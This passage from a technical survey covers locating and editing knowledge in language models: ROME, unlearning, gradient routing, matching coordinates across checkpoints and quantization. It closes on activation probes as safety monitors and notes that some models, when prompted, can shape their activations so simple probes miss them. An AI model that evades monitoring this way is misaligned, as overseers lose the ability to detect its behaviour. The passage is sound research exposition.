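Researchers disagree about how to describe a network, but they usually want a description partly because they expect that finding the part responsible for a behavior will show where to edit the model. They have tested this assumption mostly on facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. With facts, it is easy to check whether an edited model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and keeps its other answers the same.

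### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find a fact and then edit it. It finds the fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores one original activation at a time. The tracing effect is how much restoring an activation raises the probability of the right answer. If the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 without noise, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after the restoration, the tracing effect is 0.4, half of what the noise removed.

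In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs on that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that later attention layers copy those facts to the end of the prompt.

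Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes a new fact into one of these layers. It treats the outgoing weights W2 as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations on the last token of the subject, averaged over short random texts that end with the subject. The value v is the vector that the layer should output there. An optimizer searches for a v that makes the model answer, say, "Paris" without changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a". ROME then makes the change

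W2 → W2 + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − W2 k) / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where the matrix C records how strongly the neurons fire, separately and together, on ordinary text. Of all the changes that make W2 k equal to v, this one disturbs the layer's output on ordinary text the least.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, with outgoing weights (1, −1). Both neurons have an activation of 1 on the subject, so the output is 0, and we want it to be 5. On ordinary text, the two activations are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 4 and 1. Then C⁻¹k = (1/4, 1) and Λ = 5/1.25 = 4, so ROME adds (1, 4) to the weights, which become (2, 3) and give an output of 5. ROME changes the second weight more because the second neuron has smaller activations on ordinary text. The mean squared change in output on ordinary text is 4 × 1² + 1 × 4² = 20, compared with 31.25 if we had added 2.5 to each weight.

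The formula also shows that the edit is equivariant, given k and v. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, ROME adds (0.1, 4) instead of (1, 4), which is the same edit in the new coordinates. Although ROME changes weights, the location it uses is a layer and a direction, not a list of weights.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on nearly all the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. An earlier method, which uses gradients to select individual "knowledge neurons" and changes their outgoing weights, succeeded on only 28.7% of the original prompts, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. This suggests that individual neurons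 are a poor place to edit, but the two methods also change the weights in different ways, so the choice of location may not explain the gap.

### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer, it worked best on average in the middle layers, roughly where tracing effects were largest. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But the averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose the layer at which to edit it.

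In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly, and edited each one at nine layers. At layer 6, which the editing method ROME uses by default in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

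ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. One goal closely imitated tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, and even there tracing added only about 3%.

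An edit can change a model's output even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the model's score for "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and no other layer affects it. If we edit layer 9 to subtract 5, the total falls from 3 to −2 and the model outputs "Paris". Hase and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in real models: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene.

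Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feedforward layer could store any fact, so the later result is less of a problem for their account of recall than for anyone who uses tracing to choose a layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best. They studied only short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

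Some researchers now skip the tracing step. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to models' moral judgments, applies ROME at the layer a software package selects by default.

### The right weights and random weights

Tracing might fail to guide edits only because it misidentifies where facts are stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled this out by choosing the location themselves. They studied unlearning in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Unlearning aims to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep the rest. Their unit of localization was the outgoing weights of one neuron.

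The first experiment used three existing localization methods. Each selected the 10% of neurons that seemed most relevant to the unwanted knowledge, and an unlearning algorithm then changed only those neurons' outgoing weights. In both models, randomly selected neurons gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods.

The controlled experiment used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors:

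1. They trained the whole model on the 90% of questions that it should remember.
2. They picked 10% of the neurons at random and trained the model on the remaining questions, allowing only those neurons' outgoing weights to change.
3. They made the model unlearn these remaining questions in two ways, either by changing the same weights again or by changing an equally large random set that did not overlap with them.

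Knowing the right weights made no detectable difference. Across 16 comparisons (four unlearning algorithms, two models and two scores), the smallest p-value was 0.31. In one comparison, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the right weights and 0.625 for the random ones.

Unlearning algorithms normally use only the model's final output, so they might not benefit from knowing the location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the weights to reproduce each layer's feedforward outputs from a model that was never trained on the unwanted questions. The random set of weights reproduced them about as well as the correct set. They conclude that unlearning doesn't require changing any particular set of weights.

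The arithmetic of a feedforward layer makes this less surprising. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1 on an unwanted question, and training on that question added 1 to the first neuron's outgoing weight, which raised the output by 2. We can undo this by subtracting 1 from the first weight or 2 from the second. The two repairs differ only on other inputs. If the activations on another question are 0 and 1, the first repair doesn't change the output, while the second lowers it by 2. With many neurons to adjust (about 46,000 in the random set for the 8-billion-parameter model), an algorithm can look for a combination whose side effects mostly cancel on the questions it is supposed to preserve.

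The experiment's result may not carry over to ordinary training, because models do not normally learn facts in a preselected tenth of their neurons. The scores also describe the model immediately after unlearning, and knowledge that a model no longer expresses may still be recoverable.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

In the Seattle example, the edit to layer 9 changed the answer but left layer 5's contribution in the residual stream, where another part of the network could still use it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) argues that many localized edits have this weakness. Tracing and similar methods select components by their effect on the output, so they tend to favor those that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead edited the earlier feedforward layers that look up the fact.

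One of their tests used facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. Probes were not practical for more varied facts, so they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then searched for the feedforward layers that affected the answer most through those components. They fine-tuned only the chosen components of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give new answers. They kept the number of weights that could change the same across the main localization methods.

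Guo and colleagues then asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format they had not used for editing. After edits to the lookup layers, the models chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits elsewhere.

They also ran a relearning test to check whether the edits had erased knowledge or only hidden it. They briefly retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. The retraining data did not contain those answers, so correct answers suggested that the old knowledge was still present. Models edited at the sites chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy, while those edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

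Probe results also supported this. After edits guided by tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers, so editing those layers was likely to affect the probe results.

The advantage did not hold for every task. When the goal was to change the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, all the localization methods did about equally well, with the lookup layers slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. The relearning test was informative only for the smaller sets of athletes, because models relearned a whole sport too easily and the more varied facts hardly at all, regardless of where the edit was made.

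These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, whose right and random sets both included neurons from across the network, so either set could affect both lookup and extraction. Guo and colleagues compared different stages of recall, and the stage mattered most when they tried to recover the old answer.

### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA* (July 2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues combined a known location with a relearning test. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The personal data could not change the embeddings,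 the normalization layers or the last two transformer blocks.

The researchers then tried to remove the email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers or driver's license numbers of people in three groups while preserving what the models knew about the other three. They compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that could change only the weights assigned to the unwanted groups:

- AlphaEdit builds on ROME and edits the outgoing weights of a few feedforward layers.
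- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- SimNPO can change any weight, and trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely.
- The oracle raises the loss on the unwanted answers and lowers it on the answers to keep.

The localization score is the probability that a random weight from the assigned set shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues measured targeted change in several ways and reported each method's best result. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still reproduced" is the share of tokens in the unwanted addresses that the model still predicted correctly, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

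| Method | Localization score, 1B | Still reproduced, 1B | Localization score, 7B | Still reproduced, 7B | MMLU change in points, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The oracle's localization score is high by construction, because it could not change any other weights. It also removed the addresses almost completely, kept the answers about the other groups and did little damage to general knowledge. But in the larger model, MemFlex matched the oracle on both measures in the table with a localization score no better than chance.

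In the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about a separate set of people, then asked for each of 100 supposedly forgotten addresses up to 200 times. They counted a leak if the model gave the right address even once. The models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large numbers of addresses, those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle's models leaked the fewest. But SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone numbers and license numbers, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

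These results suggest that knowing the coordinates can help with removal, but they don't show how much that knowledge helps, because the oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods. A fairer comparison would apply the oracle's objective to an equally large random set of the wrong weights, as Lee and colleagues did.

The training constraint determined where the knowledge was stored, not anything about the knowledge itself. The researchers drew each group's set of weights at random, so if they had swapped two groups' sets before training, the same email addresses would have ended up in different places. Sets made of whole neurons and attention heads also stored the data about as well as sets of scattered weights. The size of the sets did matter, and with 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorized enough to be useful.

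### Choosing the location before training

If training can put knowledge in a known place, developers may not need to search for it afterward. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the place in advance in *Gradient Routing*. The model processes every text as usual, but a mask determines which parts of the network can learn from it. If the gradient for two parts is (4, 3) and the mask is (1, 0), the masked gradient is (4, 0), so only the first part learns from the text.

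Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Wherever the next word was "California", in layers 6 to 18 they blocked the gradient through every residual coordinate except coordinate 0, which they chose arbitrarily. After training, they could make the model write about California by adding a single number to that coordinate. Coordinate 0 was also closely aligned with the output vectors for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted the gradient for those words.

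They call this spread to related data "absorption". Once the chosen part has learned something useful, it also helps with related texts that nobody has labeled, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn from them. Absorption matters because developers can't label every dangerous document. In a small model trained on children's stories, routing removed knowledge about forests better than filtering out the labeled stories when some of the forest stories were unlabeled. When all of them were labeled, filtering made the knowledge harder to relearn. Routing also made the model worse at other stories.

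Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced an improved version in December 2025, selective gradient masking. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every transformer block for the knowledge to remove, and handled each kind of text differently:

- On text labeled as unwanted, the model computes its gradients normally, but only the reserved weights change.
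- On some of the text labeled as safe, the reserved weights are zero while the model runs, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all other text, every weight can change.

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The newer method blocks only the final weight updates, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient as it passed through activations, which also distorted the updates to earlier layers.

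Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories to measure absorption, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After the removal, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

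Their main experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science (strict filtering). They also trained an ordinary model and then applied RMU, one of the unlearning algorithms described earlier, to it. To test relearning, they trained all the weights on a mixture of biology and other articles until the loss on biology matched an unfiltered model's.

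The table also shows how much less efficient each method made training. A value of 5% means that ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 5% less computation, and a negative value means that the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Cost on general topics | Cost on medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | Not given | Not given |
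| Weak filtering | 325 | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filtering | 350 | −15% | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 5% | 38% |

Selective gradient masking resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did, and seven times as long as RMU did. It also preserved more knowledge of neighboring subjects than strict filtering did.

The masked model might have resisted relearning partly because it was worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test after stopping the filtered models' training early, so that all the models were equally good on general topics. The masked model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had only been hidden.

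Developers might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users, but the version with the best removal never learned biology well. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before its reserved weights were set to zero. A looser version had a penalty of 30% before removal and 88% after, slightly below the 95% for weak filtering.

The method has been tried only on small models, using loss on ordinary subjects as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Developers also have to decide before training what they may want to remove. The method can't find deception in an already trained model, and it would be hard to label examples of a behavior that nobody has yet recognized.

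### What the failures count against

The failures are weak evidence about whether coordinates are arbitrary. Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates within them. Lee and colleagues used whole neurons, and the symmetries of a feedforward layer can reorder or rescale neurons but can't mix them. Better coordinates within a layer would not have improved the tracing results, and a poor choice of coordinates is unlikely to explain why random neurons worked as well as the right ones.

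Of these experiments, only *LACUNA* assigned knowledge to individual weights, and there knowing the coordinates seemed to help. The coordinates were useful because the researchers had recorded them for that particular set of weights. Changing the basis inside an attention head would leave the model's answers the same, but it would turn an edit to a few scattered weights into an edit to many. The oracle's list of weights would then have to be translated into the new basis.

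The evidence against the methods that choose locations is stronger. Choosing neurons at random worked better than three published methods, and old answers were still easy to recover after edits at sites chosen by tracing. The scores near 0.5 in *LACUNA* are weaker evidence than they seem, because AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole modules and the assigned weights were scattered through all of the modules. However, the two methods were no more precise within the modules they edited.

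The experiments undermine the idea that a behavior has one location that an edit must reach. Edits in many places can change a model's answer, as Wang and Veitch also found for truthfulness. Removing knowledge is harder, since it must not return through another route or after a little training. The lookup layers had an advantage for removal because researchers understood a stage of the computation, and the reserved weights had one because researchers had controlled where learning took place. One could measure how much the exact weights matter by applying the same unlearning objective to the right set of weights and to a random set, then giving both models the same relearning test.

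## Does a location survive changes to the model?

Developers fine-tune models, compress them, merge them and eventually replace them with newly trained ones, so a location found in one checkpoint is much more useful if it still holds in the next. Whether it holds depends mainly on how the two checkpoints are related.

### Matching coordinates between two models

Researchers match the coordinates of model A with those of model B by running both models on the same text and choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation between paired activations. Standard algorithms can find this pairing exactly.

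Signs cause trouble in models with RMSNorm, where a relabeling can flip residual coordinates. Suppose the correlations are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A2 probably corresponds to B1 with its sign reversed. But pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.8, while pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1 gives 1.3. Choosing the higher total would therefore mismatch both A2 and A3 because of one flipped sign. With absolute values, the first pairing totals 2.4 and the second still totals 1.3, so Sweeney matches on absolute values and reads off the signs afterward.

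If one model is an exact relabeling of the other, 22 to 500 tokens of text can be enough to recover the pairing. For models related by fine-tuning, Sweeney needed between 36,000 and 99,000 tokens before the matches stopped changing.

The procedure returns a complete pairing even when the data contain no real matches. When Sweeney shuffled the recorded activations so that the two models' rows no longer came from the same tokens, about half of the matched pairs had negative signs by chance. A pairing therefore needs a test on new text before anyone relies on it.

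### Averaging independently trained networks

Much of this work began with a different question, whether two networks can be merged by averaging their weights. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), so its output equals its input. A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, with weights (−1, 1) and (−1, 1). The two networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives all zeros. If we reorder the second network's neurons to match the first's before averaging, we get the first network back.

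Researchers measure such failures by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two sets of weights minus the average loss of the two endpoints. Two networks with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), Frankle and colleagues found that training runs that share their first epochs are connected in this way. Runs from different random starts usually are not, and in 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this is because their neurons are in different orders. On their view, most pairs of networks found by gradient descent have no barrier after a suitable reordering.

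*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) provides the best-known support for the conjecture. One of its methods matches neurons by activations, as above. Another uses no data and reorders neurons to make the two networks' weights as similar as possible. Reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, so finding the best ordering for all layers at once is intractable in general. The method instead solves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes.

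With these methods, they reported the first zero barrier between two independently trained ResNets, on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They also constructed a solution that no reordering can connect to the others, so the result depends on which solutions training tends to reach as well as on the architecture.

Reordering is not enough for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also allowed rotations of the residual stream, after moving the normalization gains into the neighboring weights. It compared attention heads by the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which do not depend on the arbitrary basis inside each head. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) added changes of basis inside the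 heads and adjusted both models rather than one. The table shows the barriers from the first study for two small transformers and from the second for Pythia-1B.

| Alignment before averaging | Image model (CIFAR-10) | Small GPT-2 | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Similarity of weights | 0.36 | 1.57 | 4.75 |
| Trained to lower the loss, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 1.58 | Not tested |
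| Trained to lower the loss, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Li and Shen found a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B than for a Pythia model of similar size, so factors other than model size also affect the barrier.

These results are less helpful for localization than for merging. A rotation mixes every residual coordinate with the others, so a successful merge does not give coordinate 512 a partner in the other model. Feedforward neurons and attention heads do get partners, and in both studies these pairings stayed essentially the same when the researchers optimized the rest of the alignment for low loss. But the barrier is measured on the average of two whole networks, so a low barrier does not show that ablating a neuron has the same effect as ablating its partner.

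### Models descended from one base

Sweeney's June 2026 study more directly tested the kinds of locations and edits found in published work. In the simplest case, an exact relabeling, dropping the signs cut the accuracy of the Qwen adapter described earlier from 0.944 to 0.523.

The signs matter so much because ignoring a flipped coordinate moves the weight in the wrong direction. Suppose an adapter adds 0.3 to a weight whose coordinate has flipped. The correct translation adds −0.3, so adding 0.3 is wrong by 0.6, and the squared error is four times the squared change. If half of the coordinates have flipped, the total squared error is twice the squared size of the whole update, which is double the error from leaving out the adapter. The effect on accuracy varies, though. In TinyLlama, accuracy was 0.795 when the adapter was translated without signs, 0.740 with no adapter, and 0.950 with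 the correct translation.

Fine-tuning changes what a network computes, so there may be no exact translation between a base model's coordinates and those of its fine-tuned version. In practice, most coordinates keep their index and sign. Sweeney matched several base models with their instruction-tuned, mathematical and other descendants, and between 96.2% and 100% of residual coordinates matched the coordinate with the same index and sign. The lowest figure was for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical version. Many of the exceptions in that pair may be noise, because the fit on one collection of text produced 29 negative signs and none appeared in all four collections.

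This stability makes sense if, as Bürgin and colleagues argue, random initialization determines which of several interchangeable neurons learns which feature. Fine-tuning begins from weights in which those roles are already assigned. The inherited positions can reveal a model's ancestry. Every coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the same index in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The share that matched was 91.5% for a sibling model trained on code and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, from the previous generation.

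An edit can lose its effect when moved to another model, even if its coordinates stay the same. An adapter trained on the mathematical Qwen model raised the base model's accuracy on film reviews from 0.549 to 0.844 with its coordinates unchanged. An adapter trained on the base model raised the mathematical model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654. Refitting the coordinates made little difference in either case, so misplaced coordinates are unlikely to explain the second adapter's small gain.

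Steering vectors also lose some of their effect when moved between versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in instruction-tuned and math-specialized models, then added them to the corresponding base models. The transferred vectors produced 28% to 74% of the improvement produced by vectors trained on the base models themselves. A developer can therefore start with the old location after fine-tuning, but has to test the intervention again.

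Recording how a model was relabeled is safer than trying to recover the relabeling later. Sweeney relabeled copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps and tried to match the final models. Direct matching recovered 60.3% of the original correspondence, while chaining together matches between successive checkpoints recovered 91.1%. On Llama-3.2-1B, chaining did slightly worse than direct matching, at 66.9% against 70.3%. In the worst run, two bad matches out of 750 scrambled nearly all the coordinates, and later correct matches could not undo this. Sweeney scored any departure from the original correspondence as an error, so some apparent errors could be coordinates whose roles had changed.

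### Separately pretrained models

Inherited positions no longer help between model generations that were pretrained separately. Sweeney used Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and tried to predict one model's residual activations on new text from the other's. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

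| Map between the two models | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same index | −0.971 |
| Best reordering | −0.742 |
| Best reordering with signs | −0.722 |
| Best rotation | 0.146 |
| Regularized linear regression | 0.467 |

No one-to-one matching of coordinates works for the whole residual stream, but maps that mix coordinates recover part of the relationship between the models. The models may therefore represent some of the same information along different directions.

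Sweeney then looked for individual coordinates that had the same partner and sign on encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. This left 28 of 896 coordinates (3.1%) for the half-billion-parameter Qwen models, 15 of 1,536 (1.0%) for the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 10 of 2,048 (0.5%) for two TinyLlama models.

To test whether matched coordinates had similar effects, Sweeney pushed a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other, then correlated the changes in the models' output scores. For the ten negatively matched pairs in the smaller Qwen models, the correlation after a large push was 0.185 with the fitted sign and −0.010 without it. With a random partner, it was 0.022. The sign clearly carries information, but 0.185 is a weak correlation. Even the most stable matches would be a poor basis for copying a precise edit from one model generation to the next.

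Directions can transfer better between models if researchers fit a map that mixes coordinates. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted a linear map between models on neutral text and used it to transfer directions for concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 model pairs, difference-of-means vectors kept a smaller share of their steering effect than the probes kept of their accuracy. Even within a single model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering. A monitor may therefore still work after transfer even if an intervention does not.

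### Neurons that recur across training seeds

There is more reason to expect feedforward neurons to recur across models than to expect residual coordinates to, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were "universal", meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation.

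Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed universal neurons during training. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtracted the highest correlation with any axis of a randomly mixed version of the same layer. This removes similarity that would appear in any basis. With a threshold of 0.5 for the difference, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. At 300,000 steps, a threshold of 0.4 gave 11.3% and 0.6 gave 2.4%, so the percentage depends heavily on the threshold.

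More than 80% of the universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% were in the last two layers. Zeroing them also changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing the non-universal neurons. Nandan and colleagues describe the non-universal group as all the remaining neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. It would be surprising if a model could lose that many neurons with little effect, so this comparison needs replication.

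Universal neurons still have different indices in different models, so researchers have to match them before reusing a location. Most neurons also have no close counterpart in other models, and Dravid and colleagues' results suggest that the share with a match shrinks as models grow.

### When rounding undoes an edit

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values for each weight, before scaling. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.52 rounds to 0.5. If unlearning changes that weight to 0.53, it still rounds to 0.5, so quantization erases the edit even though the weight's coordinate stays the same.

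*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that quantizing an unlearned model can bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge. In its opening example, the model's retention of that knowledge returned to about 89% after quantization. The paper's explanation is that unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), unlearned models at full precision kept an average of about 13% of the original model's knowledge of a set of news articles. After 4-bit quantization, the average was about 54%.

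Other unlearning methods have held up better under quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that quantization raised its method's score for remembered knowledge by 9.43 points on news but lowered it by 5.42 on books. *KUDA* (2026), whose method shifts the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge at 8 or 4 bits.

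Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that the updates made by existing methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighboring 4-bit values. But accuracy on the unwanted questions did not always recover after quantization. The change ranged from −2.7 to +13.3 percentage points depending on the method, model and task, and in many cases there was none.

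This variation may arise partly because some small updates survive rounding. If rounded values are 0.1 apart and unlearning adds 0.001 to every weight, about one weight in a hundred will cross a rounding boundary and move by a full 0.1. The average change is still 0.001, but it is concentrated in a few weights and is much noisier. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) therefore measures the fraction of edited weights whose rounded value changes, and reports that concentrating updates in selected layers increases this fraction.

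Other remedies also concentrate the edit. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) freeze the base model and train only LoRA adapters, so that the change is large enough to survive rounding. Sadhu and colleagues select the ten feedforward layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, and they protect the weights most important for other text. If an update in those layers is smaller than the gap between adjacent 4-bit values, they enlarge it to that size after training.

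This lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on four-choice biology questions from 76.3% to 43.0%, and quantization lowered it further to 39.0%. General knowledge fell by 3 points. Without the enlargement, accuracy was 51.3% before quantization and only 0.8 points lower afterward. Choosing an equally large part of the model at random gave 50.0% and did more damage to general knowledge, so location seems to have mattered. That differs from Lee and colleagues' result for individual neurons, but Sadhu and colleagues chose whole layers and report only one random selection.

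Rounding also depends on the gauge. If weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, the weights (1, 0) stay the same. After a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5). Two models that compute the same function can therefore behave differently after quantization, which is why QuaRot rotates models before rounding them. Tests of an edit should therefore use the quantized model that people will run.

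### When to reuse, translate or search again

Sweeney transferred adapters, steering vectors and autoencoders between models, but not parameter components. Under an exact relabeling, components transform as the weights do. After fine-tuning, the old components no longer add up to the new weights, and the difference goes into the remainder Δ. The method requires Δ to be removable, so a researcher could ablate it and see whether the output changes. If it does, the fine-tuning has added or altered a mechanism that the old components don't describe.

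Invariants need no translation under the symmetries they were built for. Their values still change when training changes the function the model computes, so researchers must recompute them for each new model. Invariants can help match parts between models, as when Theus and colleagues compare attention heads, but Sweeney's impossibility result means that input-output behavior alone cannot align the models' coordinates.

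| Change to the model | Coordinate list | Activation direction | Parameter component | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact relabeling | Translate indices and signs | Translate | Translate | Reuse |
| Fine-tuning from the same base | Reuse, then retest the edit | Reuse, then retest the effect | Ablate the new remainder; search again if it matters | Recompute |
| Separate pretraining | Search again, except for a few matched units | Translate probes with a fitted map; retrain or retest steering vectors | Search again | Recompute |
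| Quantization | Keep the location, but retest the edit | Reuse, then retest the effect | Retest with the rounding error included | Recompute |

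## Which descriptions have supported safety interventions?

A location that survives changes to a model is useful for safety only if an intervention there works reliably. How well it works depends on whether the goal is to monitor a running model, steer its behavior or remove something it has learned.

### Monitoring with activation probes

Activation probes have come closest to everyday use. According to *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), frontier labs already deploy them as safeguards. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes, whereas a text monitor usually runs another language model over the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers.

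The main difficulty with probes is false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. To improve accuracy, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the usual linear probe with a small recurrent network, which reads the activations token by token and no longer corresponds to a single direction. When prompted to, some models can also control their activations well enough that simple probes miss what they are doing, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

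### Monitoring with the weight change from fine-tuning

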